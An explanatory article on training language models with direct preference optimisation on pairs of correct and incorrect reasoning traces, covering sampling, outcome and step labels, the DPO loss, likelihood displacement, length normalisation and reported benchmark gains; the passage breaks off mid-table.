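# Training language models on correct and incorrect reasoning with direct preference optimisation

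## What does it mean to train a model on correct and incorrect reasoning?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, then adjust it for particular jobs. One way to adjust it uses its own attempts at problems with known answers. The model writes many worked solutions, a program or a person marks each one correct or incorrect, and further training makes solutions like the correct ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with matched pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. It raises the likelihood of the correct solution relative to the incorrect one, measured against a frozen copy of the model called the reference model. Most of the research concerns mathematics, largely because final answers there are easy to check.

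### How one model writes many different solutions

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, as Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, set out. For a problem $x$ and a solution $y$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

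where $\pi$ stands for the model. The product shrinks fast. If a solution has 100 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

To make a solution "more likely" is to change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so that this sum goes up.

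Such a model can generate text in two basic ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it gives the same solution to a problem every time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Two sampled runs on the same problem will usually differ at some token, and all the later tokens depend on which one was drawn.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The model first computes a raw score $u_i$ for each token $i$, and the temperature $T$ divides the scores before they become probabilities:

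$$p_i=\frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}.$$

A method that learns from mistakes needs incorrect solutions to train on, and sampling at a higher temperature can produce more of them. Suppose a solution has reached "6 × 2 =" and the next token can only be "12" or "14", with "12" ahead by 2 points of raw score. The model writes "14" about 8% of the time at a temperature of 0.8, and about 18% of the time at 1.3. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.8 in their first two rounds of training. They then raised it to 1.3, hoping that the improved model would still get enough problems wrong.

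A trace is one complete sampled solution, made up of a chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning) followed by a final answer. Much of the research uses two benchmarks, or collections of problems. GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH has 12,500 high-school competition problems across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, each with its final answer marked in a box. Current models get close to the maximum score on benchmarks like these, and some of the problems may have been in their original training data. Accuracy figures in older papers are useful for comparing training methods, but not for judging what AI can do now.

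Writing out the steps usually helps a model reach the right answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give only the final answer. It solved 5.2% of the test problems, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out a solution first. But in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found that the models of that year did worse on MATH when they wrote their own steps before answering. Presumably steps help only when enough of them are right. The written steps also may not match the computation that produced the answer, because a model can settle on an answer internally and then write plausible steps leading to it.

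### One problem, three traces

Suppose a man changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? The table gives three possible traces. The lucky one is condensed from a real model's trace, which *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) printed as an example of bad reasoning. The other two are illustrations.

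| Trace | Chain of thought | Final answer | Outcome label | First faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 masks on each of 3 outings is 2 × 3 = 6 a day. Over 2 days that is 6 × 2 = 12. | 12 | correct | none |
| Slip | 2 masks on each of 3 outings is 2 × 3 = 6 a day. Over 2 days that is 6 × 2 = 14. | 14 | incorrect | the last multiplication |
| Lucky | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. There are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12. | 12 | correct | "2 days in a day" |

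An outcome label marks a trace as correct or incorrect based only on its final answer. A rule checker, a program that extracts the answer and compares it with a reference answer by fixed rules, can label thousands of traces without anyone reading them. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so Uesato and colleagues could match strings. MATH answers come in more forms, so the checker that Hendrycks and colleagues wrote ignores spaces, accepts answers with or without units, and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. When fixed rules aren't enough, researchers can use a model judge, a language model prompted to decide whether an answer or a piece of reasoning is correct.

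A step label marks a single step of the reasoning. People have usually assigned these labels, and they have to use judgement about what counts as correct. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and everything from there on as incorrect. The researchers discarded about 20% of the data because some annotators disagreed too often with others and some problems were ambiguous. That left 1,560 labelled solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. They also allowed a neutral label for steps that are subtly misleading, or that are valid but lead nowhere useful.

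The two kinds of label differ for the lucky trace. Its outcome label is "correct", but anyone marking steps would reject the claim that a day contains two days. An incorrect trace labelled correct is a false positive, and a correct trace labelled incorrect is a false negative. The sound trace would be a false negative if it ended with "a dozen" and the checker accepted only "12".

The label on the lucky trace is correct if it is meant to judge the answer, 12, but a false positive if it is meant to judge the reasoning. The literature is not consistent about this. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and they show one case in which it gave a low score to a solution with the right answer and a faulty explanation. They list the case as a false negative because the answer was right, then remark that the low score was correct. A checker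 can therefore fail by misjudging the answer, or by judging the answer correctly when the reasoning was what mattered.

Precision and recall are standard measures of label quality. Precision is the share of traces labelled correct that are correct, and recall is the share of correct traces that are labelled correct. In the table, the outcome labels are "correct" for both the sound trace and the lucky one. If sound reasoning is the standard, these labels have a precision of one half and a recall of one.

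### Imitation, pairs and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use the labelled traces is to train the model to imitate only the correct ones. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, did this repeatedly. They prompted a model with a few worked examples, had it attempt every problem in a training set, and trained it on the traces that reached the right answer. They then used the trained model to generate new traces and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising. *STaR* explicitly assumes that reasoning which leads to a right answer is better than reasoning which leads to a wrong one. That holds for the sound trace and the slip, but the method also keeps the lucky trace, which reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

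Training a model to imitate only correct reasoning discards its failed attempts. Problems it never solves contribute nothing, so it stops improving once it has learned what it can from the problems within its reach. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by giving the model the right answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that would lead to it, and then training on that reasoning with the hint removed. This lets the model learn from problems it couldn't solve unaided, but it still gives the model no examples of reasoning to avoid.

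When Pang and colleagues trained a model on correct traces alone, the probability of the incorrect traces also rose, and stayed close to that of the correct ones. The example suggests a reason. Its correct and incorrect traces are identical up to the last number, so training that makes the correct trace more likely also makes nearly all of the incorrect one more likely, and nothing in the training lowers the probability of the one wrong token.

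Learning from preference pairs adds that push. Each pair consists of two traces for the same problem, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and training makes the chosen trace more likely relative to the rejected one. Pang and colleagues split each problem's traces by outcome label, then formed ten pairs per problem by drawing the chosen trace from the correct group and the rejected trace from the incorrect group. Because each problem needed both kinds of trace, they added a human-written solution to the correct group, in case the model had found none, and dropped problems on which the model made no mistakes.

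With outcome labels, the table yields two preference pairs. The first ranks the sound trace above the slip, as it should. The second ranks the lucky trace above the slip, even though the lucky trace contains a false statement about the calendar and the slip's only error is one multiplication at the end of a good argument. No pair compares the sound trace with the lucky one, because both have the same label, so outcome-labelled pairs cannot directly teach a model to prefer sound reasoning to unsound reasoning that reaches the same answer.

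Reinforcement learning with a checker trains the model on traces it generates during training, rather than on a fixed set. The model samples several traces for a problem, the checker scores each one, and training makes the rewarded traces more likely. The updated model then repeats the cycle. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of summing the primes below 20, where a trace gets a reward of 1 if the answer extracted from it is 77, however the model got there, and 0 otherwise. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the same rule being used on GSM8K in nanochat, a small open-source training project.

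In its basic form, each update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the change in the parameters that would make trace $y$ more likely. The baseline $b$ is often the average reward of the traces sampled for that problem. If $b$ is zero, incorrect traces don't affect the update, which amounts to imitating correct ones. This is how Zelikman and colleagues relate their loop to reinforcement learning. If $b$ is the average, the update also makes incorrect traces less likely. In the table the average reward is 2/3, so the sound and lucky traces each get a weight of +1/3 and the slip gets −2/3. When every trace for a problem earns the same reward, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, much as a problem without both correct and incorrect traces yields no pair.

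Since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, reinforcement learning with a checker has become a standard part of how companies build reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Lambert notes that such training can return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, while ordinary training on worked examples makes one or two passes. It also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate new text throughout, and Xiao and Zhu describe the methods as fragile and sensitive to their settings. DPO appeals mostly because it can run on a file of pairs prepared in advance. But the file shows mistakes the model made before training, which may differ from those it makes halfway through. Pang and colleagues dealt with this by generating new pairs after each round, which puts their method somewhere between plain DPO and reinforcement learning.

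### Changing the model without training it

Imitation, training on pairs and reinforcement learning all change the model's parameters. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged and adds a vector, which is a list of numbers, to the model's activations while it runs. An activation is the list of numbers that represents the text at one position and one layer of the model, where a layer is one stage in computing the next token. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector added to it has the same length.

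Researchers often find steering vectors by contrasting two sets of examples. The template for this approach is the refusal direction, which separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. The labels used to pair correct and incorrect reasoning traces for DPO could in principle also be used to find a correctness direction. Adding that direction to the model's activations might improve its reasoning without a training run.

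Three questions remain. The first is whether training on pairs makes models more accurate and, if so, whether the correctness labels cause the improvement. The second is whether the labels are reliable, since checkers can misread answers and traces can reach the right answer by luck. The third is whether steering can achieve the same improvement with less compute.

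## How does DPO turn a pair of traces into a change in the model?

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived DPO from an older method of training on human preferences. In that method, developers collect judgements about which of two replies is better, train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on the reward model. DPO optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or generating new text during training. Its derivation relies on an assumption that does not hold for correctness labels.

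### From a reward to a loss

Let $r(x,y)$ be a reward, a number that measures how good trace $y$ is as a solution to problem $x$. The older method looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

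The first term is the average reward of the traces the model writes. The second penalises the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to traces and grows as those probabilities move apart, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model would maximise the objective by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring trace, even if it was strange text that the reward model had scored too highly.

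This problem has an exact solution. Putting both terms under one average and dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x),$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

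$Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two arguments match. So the best model is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each trace's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose correct traces have reward 1, incorrect ones have reward 0, and the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time. Then $\pi^*$ solves it 99.6% of the time with $\beta=0.1$, but only 2.7% of the time with $\beta=1$.

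Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every trace the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by turning the formula inside out, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

DPO then links rewards to labels with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. The model gives the probability that trace $y_w$ (the winner) beats trace $y_l$ (the loser) as $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both traces answer the same problem, so their rewards contain the same intractable term, $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

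What remains is a probability for each label that depends only on log-probabilities. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the model in training and adjusts its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l),$$

averaged over the preference pairs. Here $\hat r(y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the trace's implicit reward, and the difference $m$ is the margin. The loss for one pair is simply $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Computing it takes four numbers, the log-probability of each trace under each model.

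DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which fits correctness labels poorly. The model describes judges who sometimes disagree, and with rewards of 1 and 0 it predicts that the correct trace wins only 73% of the time. With correctness labels, the correct trace wins every time, which the formula can match only with an infinite gap in reward. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) concludes that the loss is lowest when the rejected trace has zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. The penalty in the original objective therefore no longer determines which model training should produce. In practice, the model stays near the reference because the updates shrink and training stops.

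### What one update does

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. For one pair, the direction of the step is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen trace and lowers that of the rejected one, so a mislabelled pair trains the model towards the wrong trace. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight, large when the model has the pair in the wrong order and small when the order is right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder method without this weight could make a model degenerate.

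The table shows examples with $\beta=0.1$. Changes are in natural-log units relative to the reference model, so a gain of 1 makes a trace about 2.7 times as likely.

| Case | Chosen trace | Rejected trace | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Wrong order | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| Intended result | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
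| Both fall | −4 | −12 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.310 |

In the intended result, for instance, the margin is $0.1\times(2+3)=0.5$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.5})=0.474$ and the weight is $\sigma(-0.5)=0.378$.

A smaller $\beta$ lets the model change more before the updates fade. The weight on a pair's update falls to 0.1 when the margin reaches about 2.2. To reach that margin, the two traces' changes in log-probability must differ by 22 at $\beta=0.1$, but only by 4.4 at $\beta=0.5$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts. Pang and colleagues also chose 0.1 for GSM8K, after trying values from 0.05 to 1.

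The fading updates seem to protect what the model already knows. In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) used a stronger model to correct about 4,000 wrong maths traces from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, with as few edits as possible. Imitating the corrected traces steadily eroded the model's ability to follow instructions, but DPO on pairs of wrong and corrected traces did not. Training on only the corrected traces with the loss $-\log\sigma(\hat r(y_w))$, which has the same fading weight, did not erode it either. The protection therefore came from measuring against the reference model, not from the rejected traces.

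### How a correct trace becomes less likely

The last row of the worked table has the lowest loss of the four, even though its correct trace is about 55 times less likely than when training began. The loss is low because it depends only on the difference between the changes in the two traces' log-probabilities, and the rejected trace's log-probability has fallen much further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. It is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it.

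The lost probability moves to other responses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They showed both in a very simple setting, training a model on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" took its place. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

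Their explanation is based on how a model scores tokens. The model compares its final-layer activation with a stored vector for each token, and a closer match gives a higher score. DPO pushes the activation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remainder can point towards an unrelated or opposite word. For example, subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" presumably removes much of the negative meaning.

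For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. Let $a$ be the sum of the final-layer activations over the chosen response and $b$ the sum over the rejected one. The score is $\langle a,b\rangle-\lVert a\rVert^2$, where the first term grows as the sums become more alike or $b$ becomes longer. They trained models on groups of 512 chat pairs. The higher a group's score, the more the log-probability of its chosen responses fell, without exception. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these drops.

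That last result is a warning against blaming shared words alone. Still, there are good reasons to expect trouble from long reasoning traces that mostly overlap. Lin and Han split each trace into a shared opening $p$ and its own ending, $s_w$ or $s_l$. They used the split to explain why imitating a correct trace also raises an incorrect one. Applied to DPO, it gives

$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=\log\pi(s_w\mid x,p)-\log\pi(s_l\mid x,p).$$

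If two traces share their first 150 tokens, those tokens' contributions to the DPO loss cancel. DPO then doesn't directly raise or lower their probability, though it can drift down as a side effect of changes elsewhere. After the traces diverge, they often use the same words in nearly the same context, which makes their activations similar. Lowering the probability of a phrase in the rejected trace therefore tends to lower it in the chosen one too. Long traces have more places for this to happen.

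The chosen trace's log-probability can rise only to zero, while the rejected trace's can fall without limit. A 100-token chosen trace whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, for example, can gain at most 10.5 log units. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) showed that the loss can approach its minimum as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen response. It also found that probability shifted to responses outside the training pairs.

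Experiments on reasoning are consistent with this. Lin and Han saw the implicit reward of the chosen traces stall late in DPO training on their corrected traces, while that of the rejected ones dropped steeply. Pang and colleagues found that the log-probability of the chosen traces fell in their GSM8K runs and barely rose on MATH.

Displacement does not necessarily lower accuracy. A problem has many correct traces, which differ in wording and method, and accuracy depends on their combined probability. If one correct trace loses probability to another, accuracy stays the same. But correct solutions are a small part of everything a model could write, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that displacement might hurt mathematics in particular for this reason. Razin and colleagues measured serious harm in a different task, training models to refuse unsafe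 requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, and DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%.

### Keeping the correct trace likely

Pang and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding an imitation term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen trace and $\alpha$ is the weight on the negative log-likelihood term, which they set to 1. This term shrinks only when the chosen trace itself becomes more likely, so making the rejected trace less likely can't reduce it alone.

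They compared the options using traces from the first round of training on Llama-2-70B-Chat. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Imitation of chosen traces | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |

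The added term raises the score over plain DPO by 11.3 points on GSM8K, 5.3 on MATH and 2.0 on ARC-Challenge. Running imitation first and DPO afterwards gives no such benefit, so the term has to be present during DPO. On MATH, imitation alone reaches 16.8%, so the rejected traces add less than a point, compared with nearly 8 points on GSM8K.

The added term is a fairly gentle correction when it is divided by the length of the chosen trace, as in the formula of Pang and colleagues. The push on a 100-token chosen trace is then $\beta\,\sigma(-m)+\alpha/100$, where $m$ is the margin. At $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, DPO contributes 0.05 at the start of training and the added term contributes 0.01. The added term becomes the larger one only when the margin passes about 2.2. Cho and colleagues leave out the division by length, so they calculate that the added term outweighs DPO's own push on the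 chosen trace at least tenfold at the same settings, and they worry that it drags the model away from the reference. The term probably matters because it acts on every token of the chosen trace, including the shared opening where DPO's two pushes cancel.

*ChainPrune* (2026) has since used the added term on long reasoning traces, and gives a similar account of why it helps. On general chat data, however, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that adding it to DPO cut one alignment score from 9.37 to 4.25 and another from 16.77 to 8.45. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates more. Pang and colleagues left open how their method would do on tasks without a clear best answer, and whether the term is necessary when other models wrote the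 traces.

DPO-Positive, a method that Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty that switches on only when the chosen trace falls below its starting probability. As Cho and colleagues write it, the margin becomes

$$m=\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)-\lambda\max\big(0,-\hat r(y_w)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) gives the range that Pal and colleagues used as 5 to 500. In the case where both traces fall, the implicit rewards are −0.4 and −1.2. With $\lambda=5$ the margin drops from 0.8 to −1.2 and the loss rises from 0.371 to 1.463, well above where training started. The intended result is unaffected, because its chosen trace gained probability. Cho and colleagues object that the penalty can still be outrun. If the rejected trace loses 32 units instead of 12, the loss is back at 0.371 and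 the chosen trace is no better off.

Lin and Han scored each trace separately instead of comparing the two, using the loss $-\log\sigma(\hat r(y_w))-\log\sigma(-\hat r(y_l))$. This loss is 1.152 for the intended result and 1.176 when both traces become less likely, so it correctly favours the intended result, but only slightly.

### Correcting for length

A trace's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens, so a long trace can build up a large reward from many tiny changes. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used the average log-probability per token instead and removed the reference model:

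$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right].$$

$\gamma$ is a target that the chosen response's lead should exceed. SimPO recommends a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. Its $\beta$ is larger than DPO's mostly to compensate for dividing the log-probability by the response's length. For a 200-token trace, a $\beta$ of 2 multiplies the summed log-probability by 0.01, compared with DPO's usual 0.1.

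Meng and colleagues developed SimPO partly because DPO measures change from the reference model, while the model has to generate text without it. If the rejected response starts out more likely than the chosen one, DPO can narrow the gap and still leave the rejected response more likely. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length, and when they removed this division, the model drifted towards longer and worse responses.

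Dividing by length corrects a bias towards long responses, but it doesn't prevent displacement, because the SimPO loss still depends on the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities. Both averages can fall while that difference grows.

Dividing by length also works when the reference model is kept. *FuseChat-3.0* (2025) reports an average benchmark score of 47.3 for DPO with length normalisation, 46.2 for plain DPO and 42.6 for the starting model, with the clearest gains in mathematics and code. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), however, normalising a variant of DPO made it markedly worse on two chat benchmarks. That paper points out that the division effectively shrinks $\beta$, so the result may reflect a badly chosen $\beta$ as much as the normalisation. Removing the reference model is a separate and riskier choice. In *A Survey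 of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) cite a comparison in which plain DPO consistently beat two versions without a reference model.

For long chains of thought, the choice of pairs can matter more than the formula. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used SimPO to train a small reasoning model, with trimmed traces as chosen and the longest untrimmed traces as rejected. The model's traces shrank from about 5,000 tokens to 3,000, and its accuracy rose on several mathematics benchmarks.

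### One label for the whole trace

In every version of the loss so far, the only label on a pair is which trace is better. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ multiplies the gradient of the entire trace, and nothing in the formula marks the step that went wrong.

Sometimes the pair itself shows where the error is. In the face-mask problem, the sound trace and the slip are identical until one writes "12" and the other "14". The text before that point cancels, so the update targets the wrong number, much as if someone had labelled the faulty step. The lucky trace and the slip, however, differ from their first words. When DPO prefers the lucky trace, it pushes down the probability of the slip's faulty multiplication, but also of its correct statement that 2 masks on each of 3 outings makes 6 a day. It also pushes up the probability of the lucky trace's false claim that there are two days in a day.

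Over many pairs, some of this should average out, because a correct step that appears in both chosen and rejected traces gets pushed in both directions, while a wrong step appears mostly in rejected ones. But the averaging can be incomplete. *Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) splits a DPO-trained model's implicit reward by token to see which tokens the model has learned to disfavour. In one trace, where "4 less than a dozen" was misread as 4 × (12 − 4), plain DPO had not singled out the error, but the paper's own method had. That method builds rejected traces that share a correct beginning with the chosen one and go wrong only after a known step.

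Step-DPO trains on a single step. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it as contrasting a correct next step with the first incorrect one, given the problem and the correct steps so far. The loss keeps the same form, but the shared steps are now treated as part of the problem, so training never pushes the model away from correct work before the mistake. Labelling is harder, because a rule checker that compares final answers can't find the first wrong step.

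## How are the pairs made, and how much accuracy do they add?

The standard way to make preference pairs needs a model, a set of problems with known answers and a rule checker. One round of training a model $M_t$ goes as follows:

1. Sample $N$ traces from $M_t$ for each problem.
2. Label each trace correct or incorrect by its final answer.
3. Drop every problem whose traces all have the same label.
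4. For each remaining problem, form up to $K$ pairs, with a correct trace as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected.
5. Train $M_t$ on the pairs with DPO, using a frozen copy of $M_t$ as the reference model. The result is $M_{t+1}$.
6. Go back to step 1 with $M_{t+1}$ and make new pairs.

Step 3 decides which problems the model learns from. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, its $N$ traces include both labels with probability

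$$1-p^N-(1-p)^N.$$

With 30 traces, a problem the model solves 90% of the time has a 96% chance of yielding a pair, but one it solves 99% of the time has only a 26% chance. With 8 traces, the chances fall to 57% and 8%. The formula is symmetric, so problems the model solves 10% or 1% of the time have the same chances as those it solves 90% or 99% of the time. Most pairs therefore come from problems that are moderately difficult for the current model, and this set of problems changes as the model improves.

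Researchers carry out step 4 in different ways. Pang and colleagues go through the lists of correct and incorrect traces in parallel and restart a list when it runs out, so that they use as many different traces as possible. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes what it calls the industry standard for iterative training, which is to sample 8 or 16 traces and pair the trace the checker scores highest with a random failing one. If the checker only gives 1 or 0, all the correct traces tie, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

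### Four rounds on grade-school mathematics

Pang and colleagues ran the best-known early test of the procedure, on Llama-2-70B-Chat. They generated 55,000 to 60,000 pairs in each round from the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. They also ran separate experiments on MATH and ARC-Challenge. All of the experiments added the imitation term to the loss.

| Stage | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
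|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Round 1 | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 19.9% | 86.2% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 20.8% | 86.7% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | not run | not run |

The gain on GSM8K shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth. Pang and colleagues suspect this is because every round reuses the same problems. On ARC-Challenge the number of pairs also fell, from about 20,000 to 11,000 to 5,000, as the model stopped giving wrong answers to many of the questions. Around the same time, two other projects reached 81.6% and 82.3% on GSM8K with Llama-2 models of the same size by adding new training problems, so adding problems can substitute for adding rounds.

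Repeating the procedure with fresh traces improved accuracy more than adding pairs to the first round. When Pang and colleagues doubled the number of first-round pairs, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.8%, while running a second round instead raised it to 78.0%.

It is harder to say how much of the total gain comes from pairing, because the 81.6% took four rounds and the experiments include no four-round imitation run. Imitation also improves when repeated, as in *STaR*. After one round, training on pairs scored about 8 points higher than imitating the correct traces, and doubling the imitation data closed less than 2 points of that gap. Imitating GSM8K's human-written solutions scored 63.5%, slightly below imitating the correct traces.

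Part of the improvement came from the model giving its most common answer more consistently. Majority voting samples many traces for a problem and takes the most common final answer. With 32 traces, the untrained model already scored 70.7% on GSM8K, not far below the 73.1% it reached with a single trace after the first round of training. After four rounds, voting gave 88.7%. Training therefore added 26 points to single-trace accuracy but only 18 to accuracy under voting. Greater consistency can't explain all of the improvement, because on MATH accuracy rose more under voting (from 18.8% to 29.1%) than with single traces.

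### Making the wrong traces, or the right ones

Sampling 30 traces per problem takes a lot of compute, and a strong model may make too few mistakes to fill the rejected side. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) instead takes correct steps from GSM8K's human-written solutions and pairs each with a wrong version, so its pairs are single steps rather than whole traces. The wrong version comes either from replacing every digit with a random one, so that "2 × 3 = 6 masks a day" might become "7 × 1 = 4 masks a day", or from having a weaker model write the next step.

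They tested this on Falcon2-11B, which they first trained to imitate the same solutions. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems that they did not train on in these runs.

| Training | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 31.5% | 76.1% |
| Imitation | 55.4% | 30.7% | 75.6% |
| DPO, random digits | 58.9% | 35.0% | 76.0% |
| DPO, random digits, three rejected steps per chosen one | 59.3% | 33.1% | 76.8% |
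| DPO, steps from Gemma-2B | 53.7% | 29.9% | 75.9% |
| DPO, steps from Llama-7B | 56.1% | 30.7% | 77.1% |
| DPO, steps from Llama-7B, three per chosen one | 54.5% | 29.6% | 76.2% |

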